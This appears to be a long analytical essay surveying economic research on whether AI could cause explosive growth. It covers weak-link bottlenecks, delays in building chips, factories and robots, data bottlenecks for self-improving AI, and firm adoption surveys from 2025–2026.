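Economists call tasks like building "weak links". Charles Jones, who introduced the research equation, has studied them with Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3, with which even infinite design would raise the company's output by only 35 percent. They apply the same reasoning to the American economy. If a set of tasks now makes up a share *s* of GDP and machines become infinitely productive at all of them, GDP rises by a factor of

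(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinite software would add about 2 percent to GDP with an elasticity of 0.5, and less with 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by 18 percent.

The second result depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. The gain is 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and more than threefold if it is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. The compute bottleneck argument relied on the same kind of study, and the same doubts apply about using these studies for much larger changes. Jones and Tonetti also have some direct evidence. Since the 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50 million times, but the share of business income that goes to computing fell from about 4.3 percent in the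 late 1990s to 3 percent. If computers easily replaced other inputs, that share should have grown. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's simpler version of this argument, that people have 100 million times the computing power of the early 1970s on their desks but are not 100 million times more productive.

Most of the growth that did occur came from giving machines more kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their later productivity growth, even if machines had improved just as quickly. That figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks were automated in each decade. Those estimates imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If automation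 was really half as fast as estimated, this lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

### Explosive growth that takes decades

The 18 percent gain is calculated as if no cognitive work were research. Jones and Tonetti drop that assumption in their main model, where automation also speeds up the discovery of ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. They run the model with machines improving at their past rate across American business, and again with every industry's machines improving as fast as the computer industry's.

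In the first version, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. In the second version, growth nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect the actual outcome to fall between them.

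Like Davidson and colleagues, they calculate how strongly growth feeds on itself, with 1 as the threshold for explosive growth. The first version gives 0.95 and the second gives 2.06. Although the second is much further above the threshold than the 1.32 in the six-year simulation, growth takes decades to explode because people keep doing a shrinking but essential part of the work for most of that time.

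Jones and Tonetti marked these numbers as preliminary. In May, Jones (2026) presented a newer run in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which raised projected growth in the fast version to 13 percent by 2040. One slide concludes that growth could "indeed explode — but slowly!"

### Bottlenecks inside research

Weak links can also slow research itself. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that has a fixed budget and must complete many kinds of task, some with machines and some with people. In this model, how much AI helps depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

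In the main examples, research output is a harmonic mean of the tasks, and machines take a third of the budget. If AI became infinitely productive at everything that machines now do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Research would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because the laboratory would no longer lose time to the machine tasks, and by another factor of 1.5 because it could spend the freed third of its budget on people. In general, the speedup is (1/s)², where s is the share of the old budget that went to tasks AI still can't do.

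| Tasks at which AI is infinitely productive | Share of the old budget for all other tasks | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to make research ten times faster, however productive it was at them. Beyond that point, AI that can do more tasks can be much less productive at each and still give the same speed-up. If it could do 80 percent of the human tasks, machines would have to become only about ten times as productive.

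The harmonic mean has some support from an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who examined hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a result close to it in the median field. But they compared teams of different people, so their result is weak evidence about what would happen if a laboratory had a million times as much of one input as of another.

The right numbers will also differ by field. In pure mathematics or software design, AI might be able to do almost every task, and progress could speed up enormously. In drug development and particle physics, much of the work consists of experiments. Research on AI itself falls between these cases, since researchers do it entirely on computers but must wait for training runs.

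Even very fast progress in a few fields might not raise the whole economy's output much, a problem that Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Suppose two industries matter equally and output is again the harmonic mean. If productivity rises a hundredfold in one and doubles in the other, total output rises only about fourfold. He adds that much smaller accelerations would still matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times their starting level.

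### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but reply that they do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's own algebra shows how fast that would have to be. When machines are plentiful, output can't rise above a ceiling set by the tasks that people still do. If AI takes over some of those tasks, the same people can concentrate on fewer of them, and the ceiling rises in proportion to

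(1/(1 − *f*))^(1/(1−σ))

where *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. With an elasticity of 0.3, halving the human share raises the ceiling about 2.7-fold. To double the ceiling every year, AI would have to take over 38 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. According to Jones and Tonetti, machines took over 1.7 percent of them a year in American business as a whole and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. Even the faster of these rates raises the ceiling by only about 6 percent a year.

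If AI took over 38 percent of the remaining tasks every year, growth would still not be explosive, because the ceiling would rise at a steady exponential rate. For growth to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year, or take over all of them by some date. The supply of AI labour would also have to grow fast enough to do the work it took over.

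Whether 38 percent a year is plausible depends a lot on the kind of work. At Anthropic, the human share of new code fell by about four-fifths in fifteen months. But writing code is only one task in AI research, and probably one of the easiest to automate. Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race for them. He also recalls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

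Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of Charles Jones's analysis sensible but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, largely because they expect automation to come earlier than Jones assumes.

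The tasks that hold back GDP may also differ from those that hold back AI. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably keep for decades include running a kindergarten, comforting a patient with dementia and playing professional sport. These are part of GDP, but nobody needs them to design a chip or assemble a robot. Rewiring an old building, another of their examples, is closer to the work of building a data centre. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can replace people in making more machines but not in producing what consumers want. The number of machines then grows rapidly, while growth in consumption still depends on making human workers more productive. If AI develops this way, the production claim could come true decades before the output claim.

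## How long does it take to build better designs into chips, factories and robots?

The condition for explosive growth contains no unit of time, so it can't show whether machines that help design better machines would transform production in two years or in fifty. That depends on how quickly people or robots can make new equipment and start using it.

A software update can reach every existing chip within days, but better machines spread only as fast as firms buy them. If firms replace a tenth of their machines each year with ones twice as efficient, average efficiency rises by 10 percent in the first year.

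Slow replacement matters less when the new machine is far better. If a tenth of the machines are replaced in the first year with ones ten times as good, the average rises by 90 percent. Slow replacement also matters less when the stock of machines is growing fast. The careers charity 80,000 Hours notes in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year. When production doubles yearly, the latest year's chips make up half of all the chips ever made. If manufacturers used a design twice as efficient for all of that year's chips, average efficiency would rise by 50 percent. AI chips are an unusually favourable case, because most of the economy's equipment turns over much more slowly.

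### How much growth has waited for new equipment?

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow proposed measuring technical progress as the part of growth that extra workers and machines can't explain. His method assumed that every advance helped old and new machines equally. In a 1960 paper he assumed instead that new technology has no effect until somebody invests in equipment that contains it. Solow (2001), in *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, gave the example of jet engines, which could not raise productivity until airlines bought jets.

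The idea was common sense, but for decades there was hardly any evidence of it in the data. Solow's explanation was that progress built into new equipment shows up through changes in the average age of all equipment, which barely changes while investment is steady. Firms can also add some new technology to old machines cheaply, as chemical companies often do. Updating the software on an old chip is an extreme case of this.

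Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, used the price of equipment rather than its age to measure progress. If people can buy 3 percent more equipment each year by giving up the same amount of consumption, the method counts this as 3 percent progress in equipment. The prices have to be adjusted for quality, and the adjustment can be large. The Cleveland Fed's *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress* (1999) compares an IBM mainframe that cost about $4.7 million in 1970 with a personal computer that cost under $1,000 in the late 1990s. The price of a computer had fallen more than 4,600-fold, but the price of a given amount of computing speed had fallen about 62,000-fold.

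The long-run growth rate of consumption per hour of work is then

*g* = (*z* + *eq*)/(1 − *e* − *s*)

where *q* is the yearly progress in equipment and *z* is progress that helps all inputs equally. The numbers *e* and *s* give the percentage by which output rises when equipment or buildings increase by 1 percent. Greenwood and colleagues used 0.17 for *e* and 0.13 for *s*. With *z* at 0.39 percent a year and *q* at 3.21 percent, growth comes to 1.34 percent a year. Better equipment supplies 0.17 × 3.21 ≈ 0.55 of the 0.94 on the top line, or 58 percent of growth.

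The economist Nicholas Oulton disputed the figure in *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting* (2004). He showed that the model is a special case of standard growth accounting, so most of the disagreement had to come from the data. Greenwood and colleagues had used a price index for equipment that fell much faster than the official one. With data based on official prices, *q* drops to 1.23 percent and equipment's share of growth to 37 percent. Oulton did not judge which index was more accurate. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, put the share at 63 percent.

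Even on the low estimate, more than a third of long-run American growth depended on somebody buying improved equipment. Growth also slows when equipment improves more slowly. Takahashi and Takayama (2022) attribute 71 percent of the recent slowdown in American labour productivity to this.

The evidence is less clear for buildings. The Cleveland Fed article attributes another 15 percent of growth to them, based partly on the higher rents that newer offices earn. But Choi and Lee (2026), in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, find that the price of buildings has risen relative to other goods, and that falling productivity in construction explains about half of the increase since 1996. In their model, cheaper equipment adds 1.32 percentage points a year to American growth, while more expensive buildings subtract 0.50. They calculate that errors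 in measuring the quality of buildings could account for up to half of that reduction. Chip factories and data centres need both equipment and buildings, so slow progress in construction could limit the gains from faster progress in chipmaking.

Evidence from individual firms supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *Investment as a Source of Productivity Growth*, Fiori, Lipa and Wu (2025) counted the years since each firm last made a big investment, defined as at least 20 percent of its capital in one year. In the United States, Britain, France and Germany, each additional year was associated with about a third of a percent lower productivity. Some of this difference may arise because struggling firms put off investing. The difference is small because machines have improved by only a few percent a year. If AI made next year's machines twice as good, firms that kept their old ones would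 fall much further behind in productivity, though some firms would also delay buying in the hope of even better machines.

Production can also improve without new equipment, as people learn to use what they have. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a cotton mill in Massachusetts that added no new machinery between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year, or nearly 60 percent in total. The need to learn also delays the gains from new equipment. In one of their simulations, progress in equipment speeds up from 3.5 to 5 percent a year, and labour productivity falls below its old path for about thirty years while firms switch to the new equipment and learn to use it. They chose the numbers to illustrate the effect, so the thirty years is not a forecast.

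### From a finished design to a working data centre

AI can speed up design work such as chip layout. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that an AI system had arranged the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Other researchers disputed how much better it was than existing tools. But a factory still has to make the chip, which can take up to 26 weeks, according to a 2021 statement by the Semiconductor Industry Association. That is about twice as long as a three-month training run, the longest unavoidable wait for software.

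Suppose a new chip takes two years from the first plans to working hardware, and engineers spend three months of that on layout. An AI system that finishes the layout in an afternoon would shorten development by about an eighth, to 21 months.

A fixed delay does not reduce the number of improvements. If a company sent a better design to the factory every month, it would receive better chips every month, each about half a year after its design was finished. But the delay slows a feedback loop much more, because AI systems can't use new chips to design the next generation until those chips arrive.

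Making more chips than existing factories can produce takes longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that a power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, not counting permits. Its fastest example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took ten months. Advanced chip factories can take longer. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

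Data centres can be built faster if the chips and the power are available. Elon Musk's xAI says it got a cluster of 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory building and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for enough power from the grid. Connecting new power stations is often much slower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had applied to join the grid nearly five years earlier.

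These cases suggest very different delays for two kinds of hardware progress. A better chip that existing factories can make might arrive within months of the finished design. A large increase in the number of chips could take years, because it needs new factories, equipment for them, and electricity to run the chips.

### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* examines what happens when AI can also do physical work, and predicts that production will accelerate later and more slowly than AI software. A company can run millions of copies of a capable AI system almost as soon as it has trained the system, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

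Forethought expects the first gains to come from AI systems that direct human workers. An AI system could watch workers through their phone cameras, advise them and coordinate whole factories. Forethought estimates that this might raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate combines roughly a twofold gain from better individual work, a threefold gain from better-run firms, and another twofold gain as people who lose office jobs move into manual ones.

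A tenfold gain seems too high for existing factories. The most productive firms are productive partly because they employ better workers, so the first two gains overlap. Doubling the number of workers would also not double output without more machines and space. Still, none of these gains requires a new robot or factory, so even a twofold gain could arrive sooner than any gain that does.

Next, robots would replace the human workers and build more robots. A network of factories would make the parts for all its machines, including the robots, rather than each robot copying itself. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would initially take to double, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

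American manufacturing adds a little under 50 cents of value a year for every dollar of buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, their total value would double in about two years. Forethought thinks AI control could make the equipment two to four times as productive, but notes that complex factories are slow to build. It estimates a doubling time of a year or less.

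The other estimate starts from the price of a robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and got twice as much done per hour would produce $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would need new factories, and building those in weeks instead of a year or two would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. Forethought therefore raises the estimate from five months to one or two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would do the thinking that robot makers now pay people to do.

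The agreement between the two methods is only mild support, since both rely on the same guesses about how much AI would improve production. Forethought's appendix ends by suggesting "a few years" instead of one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years but spend a quarter of their capacity on other goods, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

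### From years to weeks

Forethought expects the doubling time to shorten because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can double the number of robots in half the time. Based on data from other industries, Forethought thinks this halving would happen after every one to five doublings, and after every three for the economy as a whole.

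If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. The total time never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, the limit is two years, and if it halves after every five, the limit is ten. In the three-doubling case, 100,000 robots would become about 100 million in a little under five and a half years. Most of that time would pass while there were still fairly few robots.

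The weak point is the assumption that costs depend only on the number of units made. Since 1976, the price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings. Researchers had years to improve the panels between doublings, and manufacturers had time to build better equipment. Nobody knows whether each doubling would reduce costs as much if it took only a few weeks. AI could do the research faster, but the new equipment would still have to be built.

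Forethought's last stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build larger things. Small things can often be built faster, and some bacteria double in hours. Because bacteria are too simple to rebuild an economy, Forethought also considers animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it suggests days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for machines. Rapid copying is physically possible, since living things do it, but it doesn't follow that anybody could soon design a machine that copies itself as fast and also builds chip factories.

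Converting car factories may speed up the early doublings in robot production. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. American carmakers made a similar switch to military aircraft during the Second World War. The comparison is reasonable for metal frames and assembly lines, but car factories buy most of their parts from suppliers. Those suppliers would need different equipment to make the huge numbers of small motors, gears and sensors that robots require.

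### What robots can do so far

All of these doubling times assume robots that can already do essentially any physical job. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared the general dexterity of robots in 2025 with that of an extremely drunk person. Robots built for one purpose can do far better, and surgical robots under human control can be gentler and more precise than human hands. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tried humanoid robots in their factories.

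Robots need to be far more reliable in an unattended factory than in a trial. A robot that succeeded at each step 95 percent of the time would complete a 20-step job only 36 percent of the time if one failure spoiled the job. Robots can often notice a mistake and try again, which would raise that figure. A factory that builds robots also has to do much more than move parts around, including repairing its own machines.

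MacAskill and Moorhouse consider control and cost the main barriers in robotics. Control is largely a software problem, so a general improvement in AI might make robots already in use more capable. Better control would then spread through software updates, while stronger hands or longer-lasting motors would still require new robots. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40 percent a year, about twice as fast as the bank had forecast.

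### Could better planning remove the delays?

An AI system that planned better than any person could save time. Some companies already build much faster than usual. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months, and xAI built its Memphis data center in 122 days. A superhuman planner could order parts earlier, catch mistakes before construction starts, and run many jobs at once. It could also get more from existing equipment. In chip factories, for example, wafers spend part of their time waiting between machines, and better scheduling could shorten the waits.

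Better planning can cut the time a project spends waiting, but not the time the work itself takes. Suppose a chip factory takes three years to build, and half of that time is lost to late deliveries, permits and decisions. Perfect planning would cut the total to 18 months. To finish in weeks, the builders would need faster ways of making the building and its machines. Some steps also have to happen in order. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, many of which work on a layer left by an earlier step. Extra machines let a factory make more wafers at once, but each wafer still takes at least as long as its slowest sequence of steps.

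AI could invent better methods, such as assembling factories from finished sections or making chips with fewer layers. Today's factories would still have to make the first equipment for those methods, at today's speed. After that, construction could become faster with each generation, so a slow start doesn't rule out very fast growth later.

Spending gives another reason to doubt that design is the main obstacle. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite an estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on putting new technologies to use as on research. If that is right, free research would save only about 5 percent of the combined spending. But the estimate covers money rather than time, and it includes training and other costs that AI might also reduce.

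How much the remaining delay matters depends on how fast production would grow without it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, and find that investment delays of a few years would reduce predicted growth only slightly. Growth measured in weeks is a different matter. Suppose machines could increase their number at a rate *g* if everything they made came into use at once, but new machines actually come into use gradually, after an average delay of *T* years. The growth rate *x* is then

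*x* = *g*/(1 + *xT*)

If the machines would double every 2.3 years without a delay, an average delay of one year lengthens the doubling time to about 2.9 years and cuts the growth rate by a fifth. If they would double every seven weeks, the same delay lengthens the doubling time to about 20 weeks and cuts the growth rate by almost two-thirds.

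## Does rapid progress in AI depend on wide adoption?

New equipment raises production only after firms decide to use it and work out how. AI software reaches customers in seconds, but they may take years to change how they work. If AI companies need many outside users to keep improving their systems, slow adoption would count against the claim that better designs alone can cause a rapid takeoff in capability. Even if they don't need those users, better AI may hardly affect the economy until other firms use it.

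Outside users can help an AI company by paying for its chips, by supplying data from real tasks, and by finding out what works in practice.

### Who pays for the chips?

An AI company needs a lot of money to get enough chips to automate its research, and the money comes from customers or from investors who expect customers. But an explosion on fixed hardware would begin after the company had spent most of that money. Suppose a company has bought chips for $50 billion and needs $5 billion a year for electricity and staff. With $5 billion in the bank, it could run the chips for a year without customers. A company that rents its chips would need more cash, but only for as long as the explosion lasted.

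Running models for customers also uses chips. If a company uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research, it could double its research compute by turning the customers away. Adoption would then fall as progress sped up. The company would lose its income from those customers, so it would do this only if it expected better AI to be worth more than its current sales.

Revenue therefore matters mainly before an explosion, when it helps determine how many chips the company starts with, and afterwards, when the company wants more. If progress keeps depending on new hardware, revenue also matters during the explosion.

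### Growth from broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect rapid progress in AI to depend on wide adoption. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will improve mainly because companies build more computing infrastructure. In their view, the economy will grow as AI takes over more and more ordinary jobs, and people will reinvest part of the extra output in machines and buildings. They think the economy could eventually grow ten times as fast as it does now, or faster, with formal research playing only a small part.

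Their main evidence comes from American growth between 1988 and 2022, when labour productivity rose by about 1.9 percent a year. They attribute about a fifth of that, or 0.4 percentage points, to private and public research. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

Erdil and Barnett also estimate that output responds about five times as strongly to extra labour as to extra research. Doubling all labour would raise output by 52 percent (2^0.6), while doubling research would raise it by about 9 percent (2^0.12). However, they add that the United States spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, which weakens the comparison. Suppose AI supplied as much labour as all American researchers do now. It would eventually raise output by up to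 9 percent if it did research and equipment for research also doubled, but by only 3 percent (1.05^0.6) if it did ordinary jobs. With 20 times as much AI labour, the gain would be 44 percent from research and 52 percent from ordinary jobs. On these estimates, broad automation therefore raises output more than automating research only once there is a great deal of AI labour. Companies might still prefer to sell AI for ordinary work from the beginning because, as Erdil and Barnett point out, most of the benefit of research goes to other firms.

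The sources of American economic growth don't show where AI capability comes from. Better software has probably produced at least half of recent AI progress, a much larger share than the fifth that research contributed to productivity. Erdil and Barnett base their argument against a takeoff on existing chips on the shortage of compute for experiments and on a prediction about which jobs AI will automate first. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require only abstract reasoning. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples or planning studies. They conclude that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research.

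Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which people do entirely on computers. So far, automation has gone much further inside AI companies than outside them. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, while only about a fifth of American firms had used AI at all in the previous two weeks. Erdil and Barnett could still be right about full automation, which requires more than writing code.

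### A laboratory as its own first user

Hanson argued in 2008 that good ideas for tools come mostly from large communities of users. A common reply is that an AI laboratory can be its own first user, because its staff do the work that AI would have to learn. Anthropic says its employees first copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their text editors and later used agents that wrote entire files.

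Tom Davidson makes this reply in detail in Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks. If a company's AI is bad at some research task, the staff can see where it fails, write tests and practice problems for that task, and train it again, all without outside customers. Davidson also argues that a software intelligence explosion would not need a growing supply of data, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data.

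Current models understand the transformer because they have read millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code that use it. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written such material about it, a problem Davidson calls the "paradigm tax". AI systems would have to write their own examples, which takes computing power, and models often learn less from such examples than from human writing.

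Davidson would be surprised if problems with data made an explosion take more than twice as long. He thinks progress would still accelerate, because the problems would slow every new technique by the same factor. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, the first three doublings of software quality took 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If each took 50 percent longer, they would take 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months, and progress would still accelerate. If the slowdown factor instead grew by a third with each doubling, every doubling would take as long as the last. Davidson gives reasons to expect a roughly constant factor, but nobody has measured it.

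Generating data would also compete with experiments for a fixed stock of chips. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, cites guesses that data generation takes about 20 percent of AI companies' compute. If that share rose to 40 percent, everything else would have a quarter less compute. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion because AI needs data to master AI research. Davidson partly agrees. He thinks data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and he is confident only about what happens after that automation.

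### Where results are quick to check

A laboratory can make its own training data most easily when a computer can tell good work from bad. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself, since the rules show who has won. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through a loop, because better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which improved the software further. But this took more than two decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because developers could not safely put huge numbers of half-trained cars on the road.

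| Work | How people learn whether it succeeded | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go | A program applies the rules | Seconds for a game between programs |
| Making code faster | A computer runs the code and times it | Often seconds or minutes |
| A new way of training large models | Researchers train a model and test it | Up to months |
| A legal filing | Lawyers judge it, and may disagree | No agreed test |
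| Driving | Cars drive on real roads | More than two decades of development |
| A new medical treatment | Doctors run trials, often on thousands of people | 10 to 15 years |

Some AI research is hard to check automatically. A computer can measure how well a model predicts text, but it can't easily judge which research direction is worth two years of effort. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, predicts that self-improvement may soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because both are easy to measure. He does not expect the same for creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. If he is right, AI companies could have many cheap automated researchers that are no better at the hardest parts of the job. In Tadepalli's model, that would not be enough for research to keep accelerating.

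Davidson thinks the laboratory could get around the problem by finding a better learning method. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method works for both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people can learn string theory. So a method developed on mathematics and code might let AI learn ordinary jobs from about as much experience as a person needs.

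These examples are all successes, so they may exaggerate how often learning methods transfer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one breakthrough would allow AI to learn from little data in every setting. They note that language models can already learn tasks from a few examples, but only a limited range of them. Learning quickly from data also does not help before the data exist. Even the best possible learner would have to wait years to find out whether a drug given today prevents heart attacks ten years from now.

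### Lessons from real use

Some failures become obvious only after people start using a system. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in the tests were partly based on what doctors already knew.

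Narayanan's research group at Princeton has tried to measure the reliability of AI agents as well as their capability. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time might always succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, which makes it risky to use unsupervised for anything important. The usual tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan reports that across the models his group tested, released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

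A shortage of outside users would restrict which jobs AI becomes good at more than how quickly it improves at AI research. A laboratory that uses agents for its own AI research can learn how they fail and repair many of the mistakes before they matter. It can't learn how a hospital or a law firm works this way, because much of what their employees know has never been written down. Outside use still helps AI research, since customers who use a coding agent on their own software also discover faults that affect research code.

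### Forty years of electric motors

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. Methods are advances such as a better language model. Applications are the products that companies build with these methods, such as coding agents. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods does not bring an equally sudden change in the economy.

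In his 2026 talk, Narayanan added a slower stage called adaptation, in which firms reorganise their work around the new technology. He thinks this has hardly begun even in programming. By his estimate, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. If so, even instant coding would make the engineer 1.5 times as productive until firms found faster ways to decide what to build and to test and maintain it.

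Their main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David's study of electricity in factories. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They took roughly another two decades to reach half, and the big gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

Before electricity, one large steam engine usually drove a whole factory through rotating shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners also had to experiment with new ways of organising, hiring and training workers. These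 gains were delayed partly because many owners were reluctant to replace old buildings and equipment that still worked.

Electricity is a single case, so it can't show how long firms will take to get the full benefit of AI. Factory owners needed new buildings to get the full benefit of electricity, while an accounting firm can reorganise its work in its existing offices. But the firm still has to find out which arrangement works better, and its staff, customers and regulators have to accept it.

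### How many firms use AI?

Firms are adopting AI quickly. The United States Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied collects the results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Germany's statistical office reports that more than a third of companies used AI in 2026 (*Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and Finland's reports 55 per cent (*Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026).

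| Country and firms | Earlier share using AI | Latest comparable share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, firms with employees | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Germany, firms with at least 10 employees | 26% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
| Finland, enterprises | 38% (spring 2025) | 55% (spring 2026) |

The three countries' surveys use different questions, so the changes over time are more informative than the differences between countries. At its recent pace, the American share would reach half in late 2029, though adoption rarely follows a straight line. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question from October 19. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change does not seem to have confused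 many people.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Among American firms with at least 250 employees, an average of 40.7 percent used AI over the six surveys to early October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers, including staff who did not use AI themselves.

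Other surveys give much higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI for something, but more than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms using AI in the Census figures. Firms may not count some of their employees' use as business use.

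The percentage of people or firms that use AI doesn't show how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. In a 2026 European Union survey of small and medium-sized firms, 42 percent said they used AI or other software to help manage work, but most of these called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

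### Little effect on productivity yet

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) provides the best recent evidence on productivity, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but their average use was only an hour and a half a week.

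The surveyed executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is just under half a percentage point a year, about a quarter of the long-run American growth rate that Erdil and Barnett cite. The gain would be valuable but nowhere near explosive growth. The survey relies on executives' own estimates, and because it appeared in February, it doesn't cover what happened later in 2026.

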